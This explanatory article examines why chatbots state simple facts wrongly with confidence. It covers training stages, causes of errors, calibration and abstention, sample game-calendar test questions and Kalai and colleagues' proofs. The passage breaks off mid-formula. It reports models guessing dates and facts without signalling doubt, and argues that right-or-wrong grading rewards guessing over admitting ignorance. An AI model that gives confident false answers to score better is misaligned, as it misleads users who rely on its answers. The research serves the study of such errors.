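# Simple factual errors that chatbots still state with confidence after reinforcement learning

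## What a confident factual error is and where training could remove it

A confident factual error is a false statement of checkable fact made without any sign of doubt. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, still make such errors in late 2026, even though models of the same kind settle open problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts failures on elementary tasks with AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics step by step.

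In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three chatbots answered incorrectly, and none said it did not know. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

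A fact can only be checked against some reference, and people can disagree about which one to use. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might count that as an error because it contradicts the text, but someone who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify its reference world, the document, database or set of rules that decides what is true. On this view, a date in a novel or a game is as checkable as a date in history if the question makes clear which world it is about.

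Most researchers call these errors hallucinations. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, rejects that word because it places the fault in perception, and uses "confabulation" instead. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers "bullshit" because chatbots produce convincing text without regard to truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* prefers "shameless guesses" because training rewards guessing.

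### What each training stage does to a single fact

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Suppose the collection contains a sentence giving a minor composer's birthday as 4 March. Given the words before the date, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that actually follow. The penalty is about 5.9 if the model gave "4 March" a probability of 1 in 365, and about 0.7 if it gave 1 in 2. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the same sentence would produce a slightly smaller penalty next time.

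The birthday gets a signal in pretraining, and the signal grows with the number of times the date appears. The signal doesn't show whether the date is correct because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the text isn't labeled true or false. A wrong birthday on ten websites can get a stronger signal than the right one in a single obituary.

For a birthday that the training text never mentions, the model does best, on average, by spreading its probability over all plausible dates. A user who later asks for the birthday gets one of those dates, which is nearly always wrong. Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn from other words. Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower limit for a simplified setting in which facts follow no pattern: the rate of false answers after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly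 once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which appear many times. The limit applies to a model fresh from pretraining, and later training could bring the error rate below it.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning on questions paired with good answers, using the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. This teaches the model to respond like an assistant. Fine-tuning directly trains the model on the composer's birthday only if one of the examples includes it, and there are few examples compared with the amount of pretraining text.

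Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether training a model on some facts helps it answer questions about others. They trained three open models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on factual questions and removed from the test every question about a fact covered in training. Fine-tuning on examples gave small and uneven gains. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 30.2% to 29.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but rose from 23.5% to 29.5% on PopQA, which includes many little-known people and things.

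Fine-tuning can also make a model look more forgetful than it is. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but missed afterwards under exact-match scoring. In 77.3% of cases the problem was the format or length of the answer, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered correct answers to 90.0% of the 300 questions. Some of the remaining answers named the wrong thing.

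In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In RL from human preferences, people compare answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies a score for the whole answer. A wrong birthday in an otherwise helpful paragraph counts against the answer only if the person comparing answers notices it, and hardly anyone knows a minor composer's birthday. The method should therefore work best on errors that people recognise. Consistent with this, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the PGGB paper, reports that this kind of training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

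RL with outcome rewards doesn't use a human judge. The score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In one common version, which Yang and colleagues used, the model answers the same question several times and training compares each answer's score with the others in the group. If every answer about a composer's birthday is wrong, the scores are equal and training doesn't favor any of the dates. If one answer is right, training makes that answer more likely. Training can therefore correct the date only if the question is asked during training and the model sometimes gets it right unaided. Developers have used outcome rewards mostly for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result, so a composer's birthday may never come up.

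On factual questions, this training helps more than the other methods. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4%, on facts that the training had not covered. On SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult factual questions, the same model fell from 5.4% to 4.7%, and none of the methods meaningfully helped any of the three models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the models produced a correct answer before training. They explain the gains elsewhere by proposing that RL adds few new facts and mostly takes answers the model already holds at low probability and makes them the most likely. Even where the method works, a plain right-or-wrong reward favours guessing, because "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong date.

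*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now usually train models built for long reasoning by fine-tuning them on examples and then applying RL. The studies it surveys disagree about how this affects false statements. One found that models made fewer false statements after both stages but more after either stage alone. Another found that RL often increased false statements even when fine-tuning came first.

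### Four causes of a wrong answer

A wrong date looks the same on the screen whatever produced it, but the possible causes call for different remedies.

**The fact was never learned.** In an invented example, a chatbot gives 12 May as the birthday of a village baker whose birthday appears nowhere in its training text. Reasoning cannot produce the right date, and RL can only reinforce a lucky guess. The developer can add the missing text, or the chatbot can learn to say that it does not know. Answers that change from one attempt to the next suggest this cause but do not prove it. OpenAI describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

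**The fact was learned but not retrieved.** Suppose a chatbot can tell a user which bridge an engineer designed, but names the wrong engineer when asked who designed the bridge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish this failure from never having learned the fact. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to just before the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse.

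GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and 11–12% with it. The definitions somewhat widen this gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of the two passage tasks, but as recalled only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly most of the time. The facts also came from Wikipedia, and models have probably stored less of what appears only in obscure places.

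Still, strict scoring can't easily explain why rare facts fared so much worse. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. When answering without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited ones.

A cue can bring out a stored answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answer corrected a large share of errors across 16 models and seven languages. But the cue also gives away some information. A model given "March" has only 31 dates left to choose from, so a correct completion does not always mean that the model had stored the full date.

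Some confident errors come from a **rival fact**, a false version that is more familiar than the true one or fits a pattern better. In an invented example, the hero of an obscure novel leaves home on a Tuesday, but a chatbot answers Monday, the day the hero of a much more famous novel leaves. The model may have learned the true answer and still give the false one every time. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer would not help. When Yang and colleagues tried that with 32 answers per question, the gains were marginal, as one would expect if a particular wrong answer is often more likely than the right one. More training text could make the error worse if most of it repeats the rival. Training that marks the rival as wrong has a better chance, as long as the model sometimes gives the true answer.

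**The question was misread.** In an invented example, a user asks when the sequel to a film opened, and a chatbot gives the correct opening date for the first film instead. More facts in pretraining would not fix this error, but a clearer question might, and so might post-training on questions that differ in one small detail. Misreading is hard to distinguish from rival facts, because the first film is often the more familiar one. If the error disappears when the user spells out the sequel's full title, misreading is the more likely explanation.

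### Abstention, calibration and recall from memory

Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". It is the only honest response to a question about a fact the model never learned, and it adds a third category to the count of right and wrong answers. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. O4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

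To abstain at the right moments, a model needs to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not prevent errors. A calibrated model that is 40% confident in its best guess at a date will still be wrong in 60% of such cases if it always answers. It also has to abstain or express doubt when its confidence is low.

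Pretraining tends to produce good calibration because it penalizes probabilities that are too high as well as those that are too low. RL can disturb that calibration. The preprint reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, which show close calibration on multiple-choice questions before RL and worse calibration afterwards. The charts cover one old model and one type of question, so they show that RL can harm calibration but provide little evidence about current training. Good calibration also doesn't require a very capable model. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

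All of this concerns recall from memory, where a model answers from what training stored in its weights, without searching or reading a document. Many chatbots can search the web. One of them may give the right date for the composer's birthday because it just found the date on a web page, even if its weights store a wrong date or none. The same model can fail in an app without search, or whenever it answers directly because the question looks easy.

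Search helps users but does not prevent every error. Some facts appear on no page, and OpenAI points out that some questions have no available answer however good the search. A model also has to detect when it needs to search, and little would prompt it to do so if it is already confident in a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues raise the same problem for thinking, since a model has to detect that its first answer is not good enough before it puts in more effort. A test of memory therefore has to exclude search, as Kalai and colleagues did when they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three wrong titles.

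## Questions about calendars in video games

Farming games supply plenty of facts for a test of memory, which needs facts that have one right answer and are easy to look up. The player runs a farm through a year of short seasons, with festivals on dates that the program fixes. Players copy these dates into guides and wikis because they plan crops and gifts around them. Droid Harvest's *Calendar of Events* (2020), a guide to one such game, calls the calendar one of the important features of the genre. Nothing in the real world depends on the dates, so historians don't dispute them, and a chatbot has no privacy reason to withhold them.

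### Why the program settles the answer

Liu and colleagues want every test to specify its reference world, and they argue that games suit this especially well because a tester can specify the whole world. They define a reference world as the possible states, the possible histories and the rules that determine which combinations can occur. The tester also has to state which part of the world the model can see and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

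If a user asks for the date of the Egg Festival in the farming game Stardew Valley, a chatbot might answer "Spring 14, which is a Sunday". The reference world for checking this answer is the game's program, which the model can't access and which takes precedence over anything the model has learned. Spring 14 is a Sunday in the game, but the festival is on Spring 13, and the false date alone makes the answer a hallucination. A claim about who won the festival's egg hunt a century before the player arrived would count as unknown, because the program has no record of it.

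Liu and colleagues work through chess in detail, treating the position on the board as the state and the list of moves that led to it as the history. A program can describe the position in words, generate questions about it and check each claim against the rules. In one position, the claim that White can capture Black's queen in one move is false because a pawn stands in the way. No person has to grade the answers, so a tester can produce questions in bulk. Asking for the weekday of each date in Stardew Valley's calendar, for example, already gives 112 questions.

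The program shows that an answer is wrong but not why the model gave it. Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for cases where the model's picture of the world is wrong. They distinguish this from cases where a model may represent its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident. Both faults result in confident factual errors, and a player who reads "Spring 14" can't tell which one caused it.

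The same group has since built tests of this kind. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of small grid worlds, chess positions and recorded software sessions, then tested them with questions. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of questions wrong when the answer was directly visible and 25.3% wrong when it had to work out causes and effects, such as where a flood would spread. On chess questions, it got 0.3% wrong with thinking and 48.3% wrong without thinking, although it also had far less room to write without thinking.

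Those tests put the facts in the prompt, so they measure reading and reasoning. Asking a calendar question without supplying the calendar measures memory. A tester can ask the question both ways to find the source of an error. If a model gives the wrong festival date without the calendar but the right one with it, the problem is in its memory.

### The calendar of Stardew Valley

According to Stardew Guide's *The Calendar in Stardew Valley*, the game's year has four seasons of 28 days, and its week runs from Monday to Sunday. Spring 1 is a Monday, and because each season lasts exactly four weeks, every season starts on a Monday. TheGamer puts the Egg Festival on Spring 13 every year, and Destructoid's *Stardew Valley festival calendar, unique items from each festival* gives the same date.

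A model can calculate the weekday of any date in the game by dividing the day of the season by 7 and looking at the remainder. A remainder of 1 means Monday, 2 means Tuesday and so on up to 6 for Saturday, while 0 means Sunday. Dividing 13 by 7 leaves 6, so Spring 13 is a Saturday. The method works in every season of every year because a year of 112 days is exactly 16 weeks. A real date such as 13 April falls on a different weekday each year.

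A model can't calculate the date of the Egg Festival. The game's designer could have put it on Spring 12 or Spring 16, so a model that never saw the date in training can only guess. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards on mathematics problems can make a model better at division, but it doesn't add the festival's date to what the model has learned.

Even the weekday depends partly on memory, since the model has to know that Stardew Valley has a seven-day week starting on Monday. Rune Factory 4, another farming game, has a six-day week that starts with a day called Holiday, according to the Rune Factory Wiki. A model that applied that week to Stardew Valley would correctly divide 13 by 6, get a remainder of 1 and give the wrong answer, "Holiday".

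Chatbots and AI search tools also get real weekdays wrong. Search Engine Land (2025) reports that on Thursday 29 May 2025, Google's AI answers gave the right date but the wrong weekday, Wednesday. One answer cited a link to Google's homepage, which didn't show the day. Naming today's weekday is harder in one respect than naming the weekday of Spring 13, which never changes, because the system has to know the current date.

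### Where a wrong date could come from

A model may confuse the game's calendar with the real one. Real months usually have 30 or 31 days, so a model may continue from Spring 28 to Spring 29 when the next day is Summer 1. Destructoid describes the main event of the Egg Festival as an Easter egg hunt, and Easter is always on a Sunday, so a model could move the festival from Saturday to Sunday.

Other farming games are harder to keep apart because they use much the same words. Roots of Pacha Wiki's *Calendar* describes a game with four 28-day months and a week from Monday to Sunday, just as in Stardew Valley, but with its own festivals. A model that confused the two games would get the weekdays right but the festivals wrong. Rune Factory 4 numbers its days up to 30, so a model that confused it with Stardew Valley could get both wrong. For example, Summer 11 is the Turnip Festival in Rune Factory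 4 but the Luau, a beach party, in Stardew Valley.

A model can confuse the date of Stardew Valley's Egg Festival with those of the Flower Dance, on Spring 24, and the Desert Festival, on Spring 15 to 17. Guide pages list all three dates together, often a few lines apart. A model can learn that the game has a spring festival on the 24th but attach that date to the wrong festival.

Calendars also change between versions of a game. Twinfinite's *Spring in Stardew Valley* (2016), published soon after the game came out, lists two winter festivals, the Festival of Ice on Winter 8 and the Feast of the Winter Star on Winter 25. Destructoid's later *Stardew Valley events calendar* lists four. Some of the difference comes from version 1.6, which, according to Destructoid, added several mini-festivals. The older list was correct when Twinfinite published it and is still online, so a model may learn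 both numbers without learning which is current.

A fixed set of test questions goes out of date in the same way. To address this, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoPlay*, tag each question with the characters, items and places it mentions. When a game's developer announces a change, their system replaces the questions that mention anything in the announcement with newly written ones. They built it for systems that look up documents, but a test of memory could use the same method. A simpler precaution is to name the game's version in the question.

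### Six sample questions

Each question in the table targets one rival or one cause of error. The "telling wrong answer" is the one the suspected cause would produce.

| Question | Right answer | Telling wrong answer | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Stardew Valley, how many days after Spring 13 is Winter 25? | 96 | 102 or 105 | Months of 30 or 31 days |
| In Stardew Valley, which festival is on Summer 11? | The Luau | The Turnip Festival | A related game |
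| In Stardew Valley, on which date is the Egg Festival? | Spring 13 | Spring 24 | Another festival in the same game |
| In version 1.6 of Stardew Valley, how many festivals are there in winter? | Four | Two | An older version |
| In Stardew Valley, on which date does the mayor's letter about the Egg Festival arrive? | Spring 12 | Spring 13 | Misreading the question |
| In Rune Factory 4, on which date is the Firefly Festival? | Summer 19 | A different date each time | The fact was never learned |

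The question about the number of days gives both dates, so the only missing fact is the length of a season. With 28-day seasons, there are 15 days left in spring after the 13th, 56 in summer and fall, and 25 in winter, for a total of 96. Seasons of 30 days would give 102, and seasons of 31 days would give 105. An answer of 105 suggests that the model used the length of real months, but 102 could also come from Rune Factory 4, which has 30-day seasons.

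According to TheGamer, the mayor sends the letter the day before the festival. The festival's date, Spring 13, is more familiar, so a model that misreads the question about the letter will probably give that date. But a model might also answer Spring 13 because it has never learned when the letter comes. Asking how many days before the festival the letter arrives helps to separate the two causes. A model that answers "one day" has learned the fact and probably misread the original question.

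It's also better to ask separately for a festival's date and the weekday of that date. A model that says the Egg Festival is on a Sunday may have used the wrong date, miscalculated the weekday or confused the festival with Easter. If it then gives Spring 13 as the festival's date and Saturday as the weekday of Spring 13, it can produce both facts but failed to combine them in its first answer.

All six are cold questions, meaning that they don't assert any answer, true or false. A tester should ask each one several times, in a new conversation each time, because a model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

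### Errors that players have reported

There appears to be no published test of how often chatbots get game calendars wrong, and no well-documented example of such an error. *Orak* (2025) uses Stardew Valley to test AI, but it measures how well a model plays the game in at most 150 steps, not whether the model remembers the game's festivals.

Players have reported errors about other facts in games. PC Gamer's *Stardew Valley farmer takes advice from AI* describes a player who asked Google how to make vinegar in the game and ended up with 136 bottles of rice juice. According to MeinMMO's *Player asks an AI for help in Stardew Valley*, Google's AI summary said that either rice or unmilled rice would work. Only milled rice makes vinegar, and the player used unmilled rice.

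VGKAMI describes ChatGPT confidently but wrongly placing a character's lost axe in a tree at the bus stop. Futurism reports a false warning in Google's AI answers about Trash Goblin, a game in which players chip dirt off trinkets. The warning was that careless chipping could damage the trinkets, but nothing in the game can damage them.

These stories show that confident errors about games happen, but not how often. People are much more likely to post about a wrong answer that made them lose 136 bottles than about a right one. Google's AI answers also draw on web pages, so an error there may come from a misread page and be weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

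### A knowledge check on four Pokémon games

The best available measurement comes from a different kind of game. To study whether AI agents could learn a game by playing it, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, first had to find games that the models didn't already know. They compared two official games, Pokémon Red and Pokémon Crystal, with two fan-made games, Pokémon Brown (a modified version of Red) and Pokémon Prism (a modified version of Crystal). The fan-made games keep the controls and look of the originals but have new regions and stories. Guides and forums have covered the official games for decades, and the fan-made ones far less.

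Ashok and colleagues wrote 100 short-answer questions for each game about facts a player needs to progress. One question about Red asks which item identifies the ghosts in Pokémon Tower (the Silph Scope). One about Brown asks which tunnel leads on from eastern Mt. Boulder (the Rijon Tunnel). They left out optional content and strategy. For Brown they used notes from their own playthrough, and for the other games they used walkthroughs and checked each answer against the source.

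The researchers sent the model each question in a separate request with only the name of the game. They turned off web search where they could, and where they couldn't, they confirmed from the logs that the model had used no tools. They graded each answer by hand as right, partially right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of fully right answers.

| Game | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
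|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 100% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| Crystal (official) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 61% |
| Brown (fan-made) | 29% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Prism (fan-made) | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

GPT-5.6-sol correctly answered all 200 questions about the official games, but only 58 of the 200 about the fan-made ones. The other models also did worse on the fan-made games. Claude Opus 5 beat Gemma 4 31B, a much weaker model, by 34.5 percentage points on the official games, but the two tied at 12% on the fan-made ones. A stronger model seems to remember more about subjects that many people have written about, but has much less of an advantage when little text exists.

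The result fits the idea that models recall a fact better when it appears often in their training text, but Ashok and colleagues didn't count how often each fact appears. The questions about different games are similar in form but not matched one by one, so the fan-made questions could be somewhat harder for other reasons. That is unlikely to explain a gap of 48.5 to 83 points.

Chatbots may have guessed some of their correct answers about fan-made games. For example, one question was what the player of Prism must collect to light a fireplace. The answer is firewood, which someone who had never heard of the game could guess. The true rate of recall may therefore be lower than 29%, even for GPT-5.6-sol.

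The exact scores also depend on the grader. Ashok and colleagues had an AI model grade the same answers, and it was stricter than the human graders. The AI grader gave GPT-5.6-sol 91% on Red and 13% on Brown, while the human graders gave it 100% and 29%. The gap between official and fan-made games is large with either grader.

The check's main weakness as a measure of confident errors is that it has no category for "I don't know". GPT-5.6-sol didn't give a fully right answer to 142 questions about the fan-made games. It may have stated a false answer every time, or often admitted that it didn't know. Partially right answers don't change this much, since there were only 32 among all 1,600 responses.

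Ashok and colleagues also did not sort the wrong answers by possible cause. Questions about Pokémon Brown would be a good way to look for rival facts, since Pokémon Red is far more famous and shares its vocabulary. If models often answered questions about Brown with the matching fact from Red, that would suggest a rival fact caused the error. Answers that varied between attempts would suggest a missing fact, which the storage test by Calderon and colleagues could help confirm.

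The same gap showed up when a model played the games. At the start of Pokémon Red, an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash planned to make the professor appear by trying to leave town, which is the correct first move. In Pokémon Brown, where the player has to walk to the next town to get a first Pokémon, the agent spent its first 100 steps in the starting town and then got stuck in a loop.

If calendar questions follow the same pattern as these, a leading model should nearly always give the correct date for the Egg Festival, because Stardew Valley is one of the most thoroughly documented games. Errors should be much more common for festivals in obscure games and for small details such as the day the mayor's letter arrives.

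### Dates without a year

A model can also know the relevant facts and still get a date wrong because it misunderstands the question. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects questions that name a month but no year. Most people take "in December" to mean the most recent December. GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the question in the title and to whether any mammoths were still alive in December. Asked for the social status of Black people in Alabama in June, it answered "Enslaved". It usually gave these answers a probability close to 100%.

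GPT-4.1 can surely state that mammoths are extinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer, and in the reasoning it wrote beforehand, it misread the question as asking whether mammoths had ever lived through a December. They had, so the answer is true under that reading, but most people would mean a different question, and the answer to that one is false.

Familiar dates can push a model towards a particular year. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% for 12 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the date alone probably suggested the Second World War. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave about 50% for both days.

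The writer ran few systematic tests, and some readers questioned how much the examples show. The instruction to answer in a single word leaves no room to ask which year the user means. One reader took the title to refer to December 2016, so people don't always choose the latest December either. Another couldn't reproduce the errors with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's website. The writer replied that the website adds a system prompt, a long set of standing instructions, which the original tests left out. According to another comment, this prompt includes the current date. A chatbot that knows today's date is much more likely to work out which December the user means.

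In these informal tests, newer models seemed to misread the questions more often than older ones. GPT-4.1 did so more than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was even less likely to give the answer a person would, although it was also more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?". The writer wonders whether more reinforcement learning is responsible. One reply suggests that models trained with automatic graders may learn to treat a short, strict question as part of an exam, and that a history exam question about Germany and 7 December is probably about 1941. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

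Game calendars have little of this ambiguity. The Egg Festival is on Spring 13 in every year of the game, so the correct answer to a question about its date doesn't depend on the year.

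## Birthdays: why models guess instead of saying they do not know

The date of the Egg Festival is on dozens of web pages, but most people's birthdays are on very few pages or none. In the September 2025 preprint from OpenAI, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

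The model gave three different dates, which suggests that it never learned the right one. That doesn't explain why it gave a date at all when the question included an instruction not to guess.

*Paper close reading*, a 2026 LessWrong post, repeated the test with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both replied that they didn't know. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a wrong date three times in a row, and was still wrong with thinking turned on. It did say it didn't know when the prompt explicitly offered that option.

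Kalai and his co-authors give two causes for such guesses. Pretraining produces a model that makes up dates, and the usual way of grading models then favours those that keep doing so. Nature published the revised paper in April 2026 with much the same proofs. The new version opens with the PGGB question instead of the birthday test and adds experiments with newer models, a discussion of invented references, and a fuller proposal for telling models how a test scores wrong answers.

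### How pretraining leads to false dates

The proof links two tasks. In generation, a model produces a statement. In classification, it receives a statement and has to decide whether it is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as classifying them, so a model that can't recognise a false date will also produce false dates. The argument has four steps:

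1. Divide all plausible statements on a subject into valid ones and errors. For one person's birthday, ignoring leap years, there is one valid date and there are 364 errors.
2. Build a classification test. Half of the items are valid statements, each appearing as often as it does in the training text. The other half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. If it gives a statement a probability above 1 divided by the number of errors (here 1/364), count that as a vote for "valid". Otherwise, count it as a vote for "error".
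4. Compare the classifier's mistakes with the errors that the model would generate.

The classifier accepts a false date only if the model generates that date with a probability above 1/364. The 364 false dates share half of the classification test equally, so each makes up 1/728 of it. Each accepted false date therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate.

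The classifier can also reject a true date because the model gave it too little probability. A calibrated model produces statements below the threshold as often as they appear in the training text. True statements can account for only a small part of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/364, and the rest are errors. The factor of two appears again because only half of the test statements are valid.

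Together, these cases give the inequality:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of errors. The last term, δ (delta), measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

For example, suppose the training text contains nothing about a person's birthday and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. That is a mistake only for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives a generation error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks evenly among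 365 dates is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the model's δ would be close to 1. "I don't know" would make up all of its output but only a little of the training text.

Pretraining works against such a model by pushing δ towards zero. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70% of a model's output but only 60% of the training text. Slightly lowering their probabilities would reduce the training penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Pretraining can therefore produce false dates even if every sentence in the training text is true.

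### The singleton rate

Predicting the error rate for a large set of birthdays requires estimating how many of them are missing from the training text. Kalai and Vempala did this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The later paper defines the **singleton rate** as the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by the total number of training examples.

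Suppose a training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the text, a singleton rate of 20%. If one statement were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contained that birthday. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday missing from the training text. A calibrated model produces birthdays for unseen people about as often as the source does and gets nearly all of them wrong, so its error rate is at least about 20%.

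The number of birthdays that appeared once, 20 million, serves only to estimate how many never appeared. The errors don't have to involve those 20 million, since the model may have memorised them all.

The exact result has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. For 100 million birthday statements and a perfectly calibrated model, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0%. For one million statements, the guarantee falls to 7.7%. The simple version, "at least 20%", is a good approximation only for very large collections.

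### What the proof assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false statements. They expect models trained on real text, which does contain some, to make more errors. They also assume that each fact can be written in only one way, and that each right answer is random and independent of the others. The last assumption is nearly true of birthdays but less true of people's native languages, which a model can often guess from their names.

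Another assumption is that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Many questions would then be about famous people. If users mostly ask about obscure people, the error rate can be much higher than the singleton rate. The prediction also depends on good calibration, which RL can disturb.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

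Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on word-pair models, which are simple enough to control completely. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often statements repeated. As the share of statements that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the increase expected from the singleton rate alone, but it is still consistent with the theory because calibration also got worse, and the inequality subtracts miscalibration.

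Miao and Kearns then made calibration worse on purpose by repeating a small part of the training data, sometimes only 5%. This made the models overconfident about the repeated examples and reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The effect was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. These results support the link between calibration and false statements, but the films and short biographies in the experiments are much tidier than the text used to pretrain a chatbot. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so this wasn't an entirely independent check of their theory.

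### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle remove all of these errors, as Vempala said in a 2025 talk. The preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a table of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess because of the tests developers use to compare models.

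Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which is worth 0.0027 points on average. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that always guessed would get about three right and give about 997 false dates, and it would still rank above a model that abstained every time.

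The same scoring discourages vague but true answers. "Sometime in autumn" would be a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but it would get no points on a test that requires the exact date, whereas a specific guess might be correct.

Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. The exception was WildBench, in which an AI model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while the grading instructions allow 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains false statements.

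Test scores affect models indirectly. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores, so they are more likely to keep a habit that raises them. RL with outcome rewards can have a more direct effect because it often uses the same scoring, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Researchers have also tried rewards that give credit for abstaining.

### A penalty for wrong answers

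Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

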